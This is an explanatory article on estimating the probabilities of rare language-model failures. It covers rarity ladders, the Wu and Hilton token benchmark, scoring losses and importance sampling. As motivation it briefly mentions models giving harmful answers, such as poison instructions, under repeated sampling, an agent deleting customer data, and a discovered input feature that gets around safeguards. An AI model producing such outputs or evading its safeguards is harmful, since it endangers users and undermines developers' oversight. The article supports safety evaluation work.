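# Testing estimators of rare AI failures at increasing rarity, and extrapolating their errors

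## Why test a probability estimator on events that can still be counted?

Low probability estimation means estimating how likely a machine learning model is to behave in a specified way when that behaviour is too rare to appear in ordinary testing. Most of the interest comes from AI safety, where the behaviour is a failure, such as a chatbot explaining how to make a poison or an agent (a model that acts on a computer by itself) deleting a customer's data. An estimator is a procedure that outputs a probability for such an event without relying on a count of many occurrences. Research groups have built a number of estimators for language models since 2024, but it is hard to know how far to trust their outputs. One way to find out is to run an estimator on events that are rare but still countable, make the events rarer in stages, and measure how its errors change.

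Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure that occurs once in a billion messages happens two or three times a day. But a developer who tests a million messages before release has a 99.9% chance of not seeing it.

Real models do have failures that a single try misses, at least at the less rare end of this range. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models, all trained to refuse harmful requests, on 313 such requests. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each of them once, always picking the likeliest next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74% of the requests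 produced at least one harmful answer.

### The probability to be estimated

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, gave the problem a general form. An input distribution D fixes which inputs the model might receive and how often. The model M turns an input x into an output M(x). A yes-or-no property C equals 1 if the output counts as a failure and 0 if it does not. The quantity to estimate, called q from here on, is

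q = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn at random from D.

In words, q is the share of inputs on which the model fails, with each input weighted by how often it comes up.

The models in Wu and Hilton's experiments always choose the highest-scoring next word, so only the input is random. Angell and colleagues instead fix the request and let the model choose its words at random. The same definition covers both cases because, as Hilton (2025) pointed out in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, one can treat the random numbers behind the choice of words as part of the input.

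The property C deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Angell and colleagues counted an answer as harmful when an automated judge scored it at 0.75 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. If such a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, its mistakes would make up a good share of the rarest "failures" in an experiment of that size, and no improvement to the estimator would fix this. Hilton treats choosing C as a separate problem from calculating q, which seems fair as long as people remember it when they read the result.

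### What counting can establish

The obvious way to find q is brute-force sampling, also called naive sampling: draw n inputs at random from D, run the model on each, and divide the number of failures by n. The answer is right on average. How far a single answer strays from the average follows from the binomial distribution. If the draws are independent, the number of failures has mean nq and variance nq(1 − q), so the estimate has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/n). Dividing by q gives the relative standard error, which is the typical size of the error as a fraction of the true value:

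√((1 − q)/(nq)) ≈ 1/√(nq) when q is small.

The error depends only on nq, the expected number of failures. A hundred expected failures give an error of about 10%, ten give about 32%, and one gives 100%. Liu and colleagues say that reliably estimating a probability near one in 100,000 takes about a million samples. That many samples would give ten expected failures and an error of about a third, so "reliably" means little more than getting the order of magnitude right. Estimating a probability of one in a billion with an error of 10% takes about 100 billion runs, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) also calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

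For a test of a million runs, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Probability of failure | Failures expected in a million runs | Relative standard error | Chance of seeing none | Runs needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 10% | practically nil | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 32% | 0.005% | 10 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 100% | 37% | 100 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 320% | 90% | 1 billion |
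| 1 in a billion | 0.001 | 3,200% | 99.9% | 100 billion |

In the last row, the estimate from a million runs can only be zero, one in a million, or something higher. If the true probability is one in a billion, 999 in 1,000 such tests give zero, and nearly all the rest give one in a million, which is a thousand times too high. The estimates average out to the true probability, but no single estimate is close to it. Wu and Hilton similarly point out that once q is well below 1/n, the result is almost always zero, so it cannot be used to distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

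A test with no failures still gives an upper bound on the failure probability q. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent draws is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives q ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n. Any larger q would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urges surgeons who report complication rates of zero to use this rule. It credits the formula to Hanley and recommends it for n above 30.

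A million clean runs therefore put q below three in a million, with 95% confidence. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a rate of three in a million would mean 7,500 failures a day. To lower the bound to one in a billion, the developer would need three billion runs without a failure. Evaluation sets typically contain only hundreds to thousands of queries, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), and a clean result on 1,000 queries only puts q below 0.3%.

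### Why events nobody has seen are worth estimating

Wu and Hilton give two main reasons to care about a behaviour so rare that it never arises in training. One is that deployment involves so many runs that even a very unlikely behaviour may well occur. In an example from Angell and colleagues, a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, produces one harmful output a day on average. The chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%, because some days have more than one and others have none. If a single harmful output would be a catastrophe, the model is unacceptable, even though most tests of a feasible size would find no harmful outputs.

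Safety training makes failures rarer, and therefore harder to count. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that freshly trained models often produce undesirable outputs at a high rate, and that later training pushes those outputs into the tails of the distribution. As failures become rarer, a test of fixed size can establish less about those that remain.

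The other reason is that the inputs can shift. Suppose a model fails only when its input has some odd feature, and one test input in a billion has it. After release, somebody discovers that the feature gets around the model's safeguards and posts it online, and soon one input in a thousand has it. The failure is now a million times more common, though the model has not changed. Inputs can also shift without hostile intent, when users bring the model situations that its developers did not foresee. Jones and colleagues explicitly separate the two reasons. Their forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and differ only in number.

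Hilton called distribution shift the main reason for the work. A member of his audience then asked why the probability of catastrophe on an ordinary distribution should be representative of an adversarial one. Hilton replied, in effect, that testers have to design the distribution to include inputs that could cause the failure. They may be unable to write one such input themselves, but they can randomise enough details that some inputs in the distribution would trigger it. He was in effect conceding that an estimate of q holds only for the distribution D used to make it, and the same is true of the 3/n bound.

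The two reasons also call for different levels of accuracy. A forecast of failures per day is proportional to the estimate of q, so an estimate ten times too low gives a forecast ten times too low. Somebody worried about a shift first needs to know whether the model can fail in this way at all. A rough estimate may be enough for that, but an estimate of zero is bad for both purposes.

### The difficulty, and a way around part of it

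An estimator is useful only when an event is too rare to count. Yang and colleagues point out that this rarity also makes the estimator hard to evaluate, because the true value needed for comparison is impractical to obtain. Parulekar and Liu (2026) raise the same problem in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They object to rescaling an estimator's outputs to fit known true probabilities before scoring them, because those probabilities would not be available in a real deployment.

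The difficulty remains even when an estimator has a mathematical guarantee. Importance sampling, the basis of many of these estimators, draws from a distribution in which the event is more common and reweights the draws to recover the original probability. If the event happens in one draw in ten from the altered distribution, and each output that counts is 100 million times likelier there than under the original, each occurrence gets a weight of one in 100 million and the estimate is one in a billion. The method is right on average provided that the altered distribution can produce every output in the event. But it may produce some of them so rarely that a finite sample misses them. The estimate is then usually too low, and the sampled draws may show no sign of a problem. Yang and colleagues monitor the weights during training but warn that the observed weights "cannot certify coverage of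 unobserved event paths," so the estimate still needs an outside check.

A check at one level of rarity also gives only limited evidence about rarer events. Angell and colleagues compared their importance sampling estimates with counts from 10,000 samples per request and found good agreement for most requests. The smallest nonzero probability such a count can give is one in 10,000. A method that works at that level might work just as well at one in a billion, or its accuracy might already be falling as events get rarer, and a single comparison cannot show which. Several comparisons at increasing rarity can at least show whether accuracy is falling.

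This is the idea behind the test. It has four steps.

1. **Choose the rungs.** A rung is one band of probability, for example from one in 10 million to one in a million, and a series of rungs from common to rare forms a rarity ladder. The tester looks for events to fill each rung. In practice this step overlaps with the next, since nobody knows which rung an event belongs to until its probability is known.

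2. **Obtain references.** A reference probability comes from brute-force sampling with a large budget or, for some specially chosen events, from exact calculation. The budget sets a sampling limit, below which the event occurs too few times for the count to be informative. With a billion draws and a demand for at least ten expected occurrences, the limit is one in 100 million. Wu and Hilton paid for billions of draws in their benchmark, which Hilton said they could afford to do once because the models were tiny.

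3. **Measure the error.** The estimator runs on each event with a much smaller budget, and the tester compares its output with the reference. A convenient measure is the signed log error, log₁₀(estimate/reference). A value of +1 means that the estimate is ten times too high, and −1 that it is ten times too low. A zero estimate, which usually means that the estimator found no example of the event, has no logarithm and needs separate treatment.

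4. **Project the trend.** The error trend is the relation between the estimator's error and the rarity of the event, fitted over the rungs. The tester extends it past the sampling limit to the target probability, the one that somebody actually wants to know.

Suppose an estimator's average signed log error is −0.1 at one in 100,000, −0.3 at one in a million and −0.5 at one in 10 million. If it keeps falling by 0.2 with each tenfold step in rarity, it will reach −0.9 at one in a billion, where the estimator's output will be about eight times too low. An output of 1.3 in 10 billion would then suggest a true probability of around one in a billion. This correction uses true values only for events that the tester could count, so it avoids Parulekar and Liu's objection.

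Extrapolation assumes that errors beyond the sampling limit continue the pattern seen before it. The 3/n bound requires only independent draws from the right distribution, but the straight line in the example is a guess about how a particular estimator will behave on a particular model. The guess is more plausible if the rare failures and the more common ones share a mechanism, meaning the cause inside the model, or the kind of input, that makes the event happen. If the rarest failures have a different mechanism, such as a hidden trigger that no countable event involves, the errors measured on countable events may not predict the estimator's errors on those failures.

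## How is such a test built and scored?

A rarity ladder needs events at several levels of rarity, but nearly every way of making an event rarer also changes something else about it. If the estimator's error grows as the events get rarer, the cause may be the rarity or the other change.

### Ways to make events rarer

The method that takes the least compute is to sort many different events by how often they happen. In Wu and Hilton's test, the event is that a language model chooses one particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the next one. A vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens, so some fall in every band of probability. A single large batch of runs gives reference probabilities for all of them, since each run adds one to the count of exactly one token. The model, the inputs and the form of the event stay the same at every level of rarity.

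The target token changes from rung to rung. Yang and colleagues, who also used tokens as targets, give five examples from GPT-2 Small, an old language model with about 120 million parameters. The most common is the word "mere", at about 6 in 10,000. Next come the fragments "atten", "iminary" and "sembly", each several times rarer than the one before. The rarest, at about one in 70 million, is "soDeliveryDate", which looks like text from a database. If an estimator did worse on "soDeliveryDate" than on "mere", the cause could be the event's rarity or a difference in how the model handles database text and words. Sorting tokens by rarity doesn't separate these two causes. Putting many tokens on each rung averages out the quirks of single tokens, but not a quirk that most rare tokens share.

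A score with a movable threshold avoids much of this. In another of Yang and colleagues' settings, a simple classifier adds up a weight for each token in the output and converts the total into a probability that the text is profane. The event occurs when this probability exceeds a cutoff. Raising the cutoff makes the event rarer while the model, the prompt and the classifier stay the same. The events are also nested, since any output that passes a cutoff of 0.999 also passes one of 0.9. The mix of outputs can still shift as the cutoff rises, because one swear word may be enough to pass a low cutoff, while passing a high one may take several. Many failures also have no such score. For example, no obvious number measures how close an agent came to deleting important data.

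Jones and colleagues varied the number of queries. They measured how likely the model was to misbehave on each query in a small set, then forecast how bad the worst query would be in a much larger set. Going from a thousand queries to a million reaches rarer queries while keeping the model, the behaviour and the source of the queries fixed. They forecast a different quantity from q, so their errors are not directly comparable with those of an estimator of q.

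A tester can also make an event rarer by requiring more of the output. If the target is one exact string, each extra token multiplies its probability by the chance of that token given the text so far. With a one-in-ten chance each time, nine tokens bring the probability to one in a billion, and the tester can calculate the reference exactly. But an exact string can come about in only one way, while a real failure usually has many, and finding them all is much of what makes estimation hard. Yang and colleagues tried a looser requirement, that the output contain three given tokens, either in a set order or in any order. Their ordered events range from 2.6 in 1,000 ("the", "was", "and") down to 1.2 in a million ("the", "was", "connect"). Every event has three tokens, though, and the rarer ones just use rarer words, so this is still sorting different events by rarity. Adding requirements to one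 event would be cleaner. For example, requiring "the", "was" and "connect" to appear in that order makes the event about three times rarer than allowing any order.

The remaining option is to change the model while keeping the event and the inputs fixed. Developers often save copies of a model as they train it. An early copy from safety training might give a certain harmful answer once in 1,000 tries, a later copy once in 100,000, and the finished model too rarely to count. Each copy would be one step between a permissive model and the model of interest. This option best matches what a developer wants to know, because the failure is the same at every step. But it takes a lot of compute, because every copy needs its own reference runs. It also assumes that the partly trained copies fail for the same reasons as the finished model, although training may well have removed some of those reasons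 and left others.

Using two kinds of ladder helps separate the effect of rarity from other effects, because each kind changes something different along with rarity. If an estimator's error grows at a similar rate on the sorted-token ladder and the rising-threshold ladder, rarity is the more likely explanation.

### The Wu and Hilton benchmark

The best-developed test so far is a ladder of sorted tokens. Wu and Hilton used three small transformers, the kind of network behind most current language models, with one, two and four layers. All three have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens and an internal state of 512 numbers at each position, and they learned from web text and Python code. The models receive inputs from eight distributions:

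| Name | Length in tokens | What the inputs look like |
|---|---|---|
| hex | 33 | Random hexadecimal characters |
| camel | 33 | Capitalised word pieces, as in Python variable names |
| colon | 34 | Python tokens, always ending with a colon |
| if | 34 | Python tokens, always starting with "if" |
| caps | 21 | "He screamed:" or "She screamed:", then capitals and punctuation |
| english | 26 | English words and punctuation |
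| spanish | 25 | Word pieces at their frequency in Spanish text |
| icl | 29 | A pattern like "A for American R for Return", ending with a random letter and "for" |

The random tokens in each input are independent, so most inputs are gibberish. Wu and Hilton developed their estimators on only the first four distributions and settled the details before trying the other four.

For each of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, they ran the model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs, or about 100 billion runs in all, and counted how often each token was the model's top prediction. For each combination, they then picked 256 tokens at random from those with a reference probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The hex distribution had only 159 such tokens on the two-layer model and 135 on the four-layer model, so they used all of them. This gave 5,926 targets in total.

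Each estimator gets a budget of about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. Wu and Hilton chose this budget so that naive sampling "would almost never result in any positive estimates" in the range. This holds for most of the range but not for the top, since naive sampling has a 48% chance of at least one hit at a probability of one in 100,000, and a 6% chance at one in a million. The budget also had to be large enough for Quadratic Logit Decomposition, an estimator that splits each sample of the model's internal activations into two parts and pairs each first part with every second part. This turns 2¹⁶ real samples into 2³² artificial ones, enough to register an event with a probability of one in a billion.

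Estimators given the same number of model calls can still use different amounts of computation. One of the two importance samplers makes 50% more calls to warm up, and both need gradients, which take extra computation. Quadratic Logit Decomposition reuses the same samples for all 256 tokens. Parulekar and Liu later ran their own new estimator on the benchmark and report that it takes 300 to 400 times as long per target as Quadratic Logit Decomposition, though both start from the same 2¹⁶ activations.

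The importance samplers also have a temperature that must be tuned. It controls how strongly the sampler favours inputs that push the model toward the target token, and is separate from the temperature used to pick the model's words. Wu and Hilton tried nine values between 0.2 and 5 for each sampler, model and distribution, and kept the one that did best on 100 tokens more common than the test tokens, with probabilities from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. This is good practice, because anybody estimating an event too rare to count would also have to tune on more common ones. It also means that the test already contains a small extrapolation. A temperature that suits tokens at one in 10,000 may not suit tokens at one in a billion, and if so, part of the error on the rarest tokens comes from the tuning. Wu and Hilton think that tuning on more and rarer tokens would have helped moderately.

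The researchers did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC's shorter account, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, calls independent tokens "a pretty restrictive choice" and admits that a developer worried about a single token could just block it with a filter. The failures that worry people involve long outputs or actions in the world. But the benchmark does provide thousands of targets with known answers.

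Wu and Hilton averaged each estimator's score over the whole range of rarity, so their published scores don't show how accuracy changes as targets get rarer. Parulekar and Liu later divided the range into five bands by the number of hits in the reference runs: 5 to 20, 20 to 50, 50 to 200, 200 to 2,000, and above 2,000. Each band holds between 230 and 525 targets per model size, which is enough to test estimators at increasing rarity.

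### Noise and selection in the references

A reference probability obtained by counting is itself an estimate. At a true probability of one in a billion, 2³² runs give 4.3 expected hits, and Parulekar and Liu put the relative standard error at 48%. The error falls to 15% at one in 100 million and 4.8% at one in 10 million. In signed log error, these are about 0.21, 0.07 and 0.02. Requiring at least ten expected hits would put the sampling limit at 2.3 in a billion, so the benchmark extends slightly below what its references can support. About 22% of the targets have references with fewer than 20 hits.

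This matters less because the estimators' own errors are much larger. Parulekar and Liu found that two estimators' errors had a standard deviation across tokens of 0.6 to 3.1 on the same scale. They still repeated their main comparisons without targets that had fewer than 20 hits, and again without those that had fewer than 50. These cutoffs limit the relative error to about 22% and 14%, respectively.

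Noise alone would make the references in the bottom rung less precise without biasing them, but selection biases them upward. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so the same counts determine which tokens enter the benchmark, which rung they join, and what their references are. A token needs at least five hits to clear the floor of one in a billion. A token whose true probability is half the floor has about a 7% chance of getting five or more hits, and if it does, its reference is at least 2.3 times too high. A token at twice the floor has about a 7% chance of getting fewer than five hits, in which case it drops out and the benchmark loses a reference that was too low.

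This effect is partly offset because some tokens with higher true probabilities get fewer hits than expected and also land on the lowest rung. If every tenfold range of true probability held equally many tokens, the true probabilities of tokens with exactly five hits would average to their reference value, but the average of their logarithms would still be about 0.05 below the reference's logarithm. Because rarer tokens are more numerous, the gap widens to perhaps 0.07. The one-layer model has about 800 targets per tenfold range in the lowest of the five bands and about 375 in the highest. A perfect estimator would therefore seem to underestimate slightly on the lowest rung.

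An error of 0.07 would matter little in the middle of the ladder, but at the bottom it distorts the error trend just where the tester starts to extrapolate. The tester can avoid this by splitting the reference runs, using one half to choose and sort the tokens and the other half to supply the references, so that luck in the first half doesn't affect the references. This makes the references noisier. With half of the runs, a token at one in a billion has a 12% chance of no hits in the second half, so the tester would have to raise the floor.

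### References without counting

Counting occurrences is impractical for events this rare with a model of any size. Yang and colleagues therefore chose events whose probability they could find without waiting for them to happen. In their main setting, Token Presence, the prompt is fixed and the model samples its tokens at random. The event is that a given token appears anywhere in an output of 10, 30 or 50 tokens.

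Before each pick, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The method adds up the probabilities that the model gives to the target token v along one output, for as long as v has not appeared:

Σ Pr(next token is v, given the text so far), summed over the positions before v has appeared.

Suppose the model gives v a probability of one in 10 billion at each of ten positions. That output contributes one in a billion to the average, even though v never appeared in it. The average over many outputs is right because v can first appear at only one position, so the chance that it appears at all is the sum of the chances that it first appears at position 1, at position 2 and so on. The model computes each of these chances exactly, given the text so far. One output also gives a contribution for every other token in the vocabulary.

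Yang and colleagues used 1,024,000 outputs from Gemma-2, a Google model with 2.6 billion parameters, to estimate a reference probability of 1.08 in a billion for the token "meio", with a relative standard error of 1.3%. Counting would have needed about five trillion outputs to reach the same precision. On GPT-2 Small, the rarest target for outputs of 50 tokens was "ThumbnailImage", with a reference probability of 4 in a billion and an error of 0.7%.

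These error figures can be too small when the sample misses a rare phrase that makes the token much more likely. Suppose a token is almost impossible in ordinary text but has an even chance of appearing after some phrase that the model writes once in a billion outputs. That phrase adds 0.5 in a billion to the token's true probability. A million outputs would almost certainly not include the phrase, so the reference would be too low. The standard error is calculated from the same million outputs, so it would not reflect the missing probability.

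The shortcut also works only for simple events, and references tend to be worse for events that more closely resemble real failures. When the output must contain three tokens, an output contributes only after two of them have appeared, and the errors rise to 7% and 9% for the rarest events, which happen a few times in a million outputs. For the profanity classifier, Yang and colleagues had to count occurrences instead. Their reference for ten-token outputs from GPT-2 Small, at a cutoff of 0.999, has an error of 15%, even though the event is more common, at about once in 12,000 outputs.

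The estimators under test cannot use the shortcut. They are given only whether the token appeared, as they would be with an ordinary failure. However, their search is guided by the probability that the model gives to the target token at each step, and few real failures come with so good a guide. Yang and colleagues defend single tokens as stand-ins partly because Jones and colleagues used keywords as a sign of harmful information. That argument is reasonable but limited, since a token such as "ThumbnailImage" is harmless and is useful here because the correct answer is known.

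### Scoring a single estimate

If the true probability q is one in 10 million, an estimate of one in a million is ten times too high, and an estimate of one in 100 million is ten times too low. Ordinary squared error is useless here because both errors are tiny, and any mistake about a more common event would outweigh them. Dividing the error by q before squaring gives the relative squared error, (estimate/q − 1)², which is not much better. The overestimate scores 81 and the underestimate 0.81. An estimate of zero scores 1, so an estimator can get a fairly good score by finding nothing. Yang and colleagues found an example of this with the token "TheNitrome", which has a probability of about one in 10 billion. Its estimates were the worst of the tokens they plotted, scattered and mostly too low, yet relative squared error showed the largest improvement over naive sampling for that token.

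The signed log error, log₁₀(estimate/q), is +1 for a tenfold overestimate and −1 for a tenfold underestimate. Squaring it gives 1 for both (or 5.3 in natural logarithms, which Wu and Hilton seem to use). The squared log error is easy to understand and does not depend on how rare the event is, but it is not a proper scoring rule, meaning a score under which the best strategy is to report an honest expectation. Suppose somebody thinks q is equally likely to be one in a million or one in 100 million. The expected probability, which is the right number for predicting how many failures will occur, is about 5 in 10 million. The report with the best expected squared log error is the midpoint on the log scale, one in 10 million, which is five times lower.

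Wu and Hilton therefore used the Itakura–Saito loss as their main score:

q/estimate − ln(q/estimate) − 1.

It is zero when the estimate is right, it depends only on the ratio, and it is proper. For the overestimate, the ratio q/estimate is 0.1, and the loss is 0.1 + 2.30 − 1 = 1.40. For the underestimate, the ratio is 10, and the loss is 10 − 2.30 − 1 = 6.70. Underestimates cost more, and the gap widens quickly. At a hundredfold, the losses are 3.6 and 94. (ARC's summary prints the formula with the estimate and the truth swapped, which would make overestimates the costlier mistake. The paper has it the right way round.)

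How much worse should an underestimate be? That depends on what the estimate is for, and Parulekar and Liu turned the question into a setting. Their Shifted-Power Bregman loss, with p for the estimate, is

q^(α−2) × ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from q to p.

The integral adds up the distance between t and the truth as t moves from the truth to the estimate. The factor (t + ε)^(−α) gives more weight to values of t near zero, and a larger α strengthens this effect. The small number ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The factor in front removes the effect of rarity, so a tenfold error gives about the same loss at any q. An optional further factor gives rarer events more weight.

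If ε is negligible, α = 2 gives exactly the Itakura–Saito loss. At α = 1.5, the loss is 2(√m + 1/√m − 2), where m is the estimate divided by q. Replacing m with 1/m doesn't change this loss, so the tenfold overestimate and the tenfold underestimate both score 2.96. At α = 3, which Parulekar and Liu suggest for audits of catastrophic risk, the overestimate scores 0.405 and the underestimate 40.5. Changing α can reverse the ranking of two estimators, so a ranking means little unless the tester says which kind of error was meant to be penalized more.

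| Score, for a true probability of one in 10 million | Tenfold overestimate | Tenfold underestimate | Estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative squared error | 81 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Signed log error | +1 | −1 | Undefined |
| Squared log error (base 10) | 1 | 1 | Infinite |
| Itakura–Saito loss | 1.40 | 6.70 | Infinite |
| Shifted-Power Bregman, α = 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 | About 330 |
| Shifted-Power Bregman, α = 2 | 1.40 | 6.70 | About 300,000 |

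### Zero estimates and the correction fit

The last column shows a practical problem, because importance samplers often return zero. The two Shifted-Power Bregman entries use the values of ε that Parulekar and Liu chose, 3.5 in a trillion for α = 1.5 and 0.33 in a trillion for α = 2. In effect, the loss treats a zero as an estimate of ε. When Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude, their main comparisons still held, but scores for the estimators that often return zero fell steeply as ε grew.

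If a zero counts as an estimate of ε, the penalty for it shrinks as the event gets rarer. At α = 1.5, the penalty is about 3,400 when the true probability is one in 100,000, 330 at one in 10 million and 30 at one in a billion. On a rarity ladder covering that range, an estimator that always returned zero would appear to get a hundred times better as the events got rarer.

Yang and colleagues give a zero an infinite error instead. They run the estimator many times on each event and report the 95th percentile of the absolute log error, so a value of 1 means that 95% of the runs came within a factor of ten. The result is infinite if 6% of the runs return zero, but it may not reflect the zeros at all if 4% do. Leaving zeros out is worse, because that scores the estimator only on the targets it found. The simplest remedy is to count the zeros and report their share at each level of rarity, beside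 the errors of the other estimates.

Wu and Hilton instead replaced every output x with ax^c + b before scoring, choosing a, b and c to minimise the loss against the known references. The constant b raises every zero to a small positive number. They fitted this correction separately for each estimator and distribution, and scored each token with a correction fitted to the other tokens, to avoid tailoring it to individual tokens.

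Parulekar and Liu's objection, that nobody would have those references in a real deployment, is especially serious for a rarity ladder. An estimator might be correct at one in 100,000, ten times too low at one in 10 million and 100 times too low at one in a billion. Plotted against the true probabilities on log scales, its outputs lie on a line with a slope of 1.5 instead of 1. Setting c to 2/3 and choosing a suitable a makes every output match the true probability, so the estimator gets a perfect score. The correction has removed the error trend that the test was meant to measure. Scoring each token with a fit based on the others does not help, because the others span the same range of rarity.

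At the other extreme, the correction turns an estimator that returns only zeros into the best possible constant. Wu and Hilton use this constant to represent naive sampling. Its average Itakura–Saito loss in their results is about 2.5 to 2.6, instead of infinity.

The fit does answer the narrower question of whether an estimator's outputs carry any information about which targets are more likely. One could also legitimately fit a correction on the more common failures and apply it unchanged to the rarer ones. That is extrapolation, and its success would be a finding about the estimator. A correction fitted and scored on the same range only makes the estimator look better than its raw outputs.

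### Bias and spread on each rung

A single average loss also hides the difference between bias and spread. The mean squared log error is the square of the bias plus the square of the spread, so an estimator that is ten times too high on every target scores 1, and so does one that is ten times too high on half of them and ten times too low on the rest. The first has a bias of +1 and no spread, so anyone who knows this can correct it by dividing its outputs by ten, while the second has a spread of 1 and no bias to correct. Pooling the rungs can also hide a trend, because an estimator that runs high on common events and low on rare ones can have an average bias of zero and still be getting steadily worse.

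The spread comes from chance in the estimator's sampling and from differences between targets. Parulekar and Liu separated these two sources by running two estimators five times on each of 264 targets. Repeated runs on the same target typically differed by 0.10 or less on the log scale, while the average errors of different targets had a standard deviation of between 0.6 and 3.1. Differences between runs made up at most 1.2% of the total variance. So an estimator that gives the same answer five times may still be off by a factor of ten or more, and detecting this requires testing more targets rather than repeating runs.

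The spread of the errors determines how many targets each rung needs. Splitting 256 target tokens evenly over four rungs puts 64 on each. If the spread is 1, the average error on a rung has a standard error of 0.125, and the difference between neighbouring rungs has a standard error of about 0.18. A bias that falls by 0.2 with each tenfold step would barely show. With 400 targets on each rung, the standard error of the difference drops to 0.07 and the fall is clear. If the spread is 3, the same precision requires 3,600 targets per rung.

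## How should different estimators degrade in theory?

How an estimator's errors change with rarity depends largely on how it works. Brute-force sampling gets noisier as failures get rarer but stays right on average. An estimator that fits a curve to the model's internal numbers may give almost the same answer on every run and still be further off at each rarer level. A method that searches for failures can do well down to some level of rarity and then start returning zeros. A steady drift is fairly easy to project past the sampling limit, but a sudden switch to zeros is much harder to predict, because there may be little sign of it at the levels where failures are common enough to count.

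### Standards from rare-event simulation

Simulation experts in telecommunications, finance and reliability engineering faced this problem long before it came up for language models. L'Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues, in *Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation*, define the two usual standards for an estimator. Both assume a rarity parameter that can make the event arbitrarily rare. Let Y be the estimator's output from a single draw, and suppose Y equals q on average.

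Bounded relative error means the standard deviation of Y, divided by q, stays below some fixed bound however rare the event becomes. The same number of draws then guarantees the same percentage accuracy for a one-in-a-billion event as for a one-in-100,000 event.

Logarithmic efficiency is a weaker standard. It requires that

ln E[Y²] / (2 ln q) → 1 as q → 0,

where E[Y²] is the average of Y². If the ratio settles at some value r below 1, the relative error grows roughly like q^(r − 1). With brute-force sampling, Y is either 0 or 1, so E[Y²] equals q and r is 1/2. The relative error therefore grows 100-fold between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. If r were 0.9, it would grow only 2.5-fold. A value of 1 rules out growth like any power of 1/q but still allows slower growth. In an example from L'Ecuyer and colleagues, the relative variance is a polynomial in ln(1/q). If that polynomial is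 a simple square, the relative error grows 1.8-fold over the same range.

Both standards describe limits, so an estimator can meet them and still be inaccurate when the failure probability is one in a billion. They don't account for computing time, and they apply only to unbiased estimators. They also require a parameter that gradually makes the event rarer. A rising threshold is such a parameter, but a ladder of sorted tokens has none, since nothing gradually turns "mere" into "soDeliveryDate".

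### Importance sampling

The reweighting in importance sampling rests on a simple identity. If D(x) and A(x) are the probabilities of an input x under the original distribution D and the altered distribution A, then

q = E[C(M(x))] with x drawn from D
  = E[(D(x)/A(x)) × C(M(x))] with x drawn from A.

The ratio D(x)/A(x) is the weight of the input x. The accuracy depends on two properties of A. One is the hit rate h, the share of draws from A that are failures. The other is how unequal the weights of those failures are, which v measures as their variance divided by the square of their mean. With n independent draws, the relative standard error is

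√(((1 + v)/h − 1)/n).

The probability q does not appear in this formula. If one draw in ten is a failure and v is 4, then 65,536 draws give an error of 2.7%, whether q is one in 100,000 or one in a billion. An importance sampler has bounded relative error if h stays above some floor and v stays below some ceiling as failures get rarer. When A is the same as D, all the weights are 1 and h equals q, so the formula gives the brute-force error. The best possible A would draw only failures, in proportion to their original probabilities. Then h is 1, v is 0 and a single draw gives q exactly, but building this distribution requires knowing q.

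Practical methods therefore approximate it. L'Ecuyer and colleagues warn that an approximation can be good for most cases and still produce badly behaved weights in the rest. They also note that the relative variance is often harder to estimate than q itself, so a small reported standard error is weak evidence of accuracy.

The two importance samplers that Wu and Hilton tested both rely on logits, the scores that a model gives to every token in its vocabulary before it outputs the token with the highest one. The simpler sampler, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), looks for input tokens that raise the logit of the target token:

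1. Start with A equal to D.
2. Draw 256 inputs from A and run the model on them.
3. Compute the gradient of the target's logit for each input. This approximates how much the logit would change if a different token stood at a given position.
4. Average the gradients over the batch and blend them with those of earlier batches, whose influence shrinks by 10% each time. The result is a score sᵢ(xᵢ) for every possible token xᵢ at every position i.
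5. Calculate the reweighted estimate of q from this batch.
6. Make the new chance of drawing token xᵢ at position i proportional to Dᵢ(xᵢ) × exp(sᵢ(xᵢ)/T), where T is the temperature, and return to step 2.

After 256 batches, ITGIS outputs the average of the 256 estimates. The standard definitions do not quite fit such a method, because A itself depends on random draws. Tuffin and Ridder (2012), in *Probabilistic Bounded Relative Error for Rare Event Simulation Learning Techniques*, raise this problem for estimators that learn their sampling parameters.

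A more practical weakness is that ITGIS chooses the token at each position independently. Wu and Hilton give the example of a target whose logit is high only when the last two input tokens are the same. Suppose each of those positions holds one of 100 equally likely tokens, so they match one time in 100. A sampler that chooses the tokens independently can make matches common only by favouring one particular token in both positions. It would then keep finding the same matching pair, which has a probability of one in 10,000, and would typically miss the other 99, making its estimate 100 times too low.

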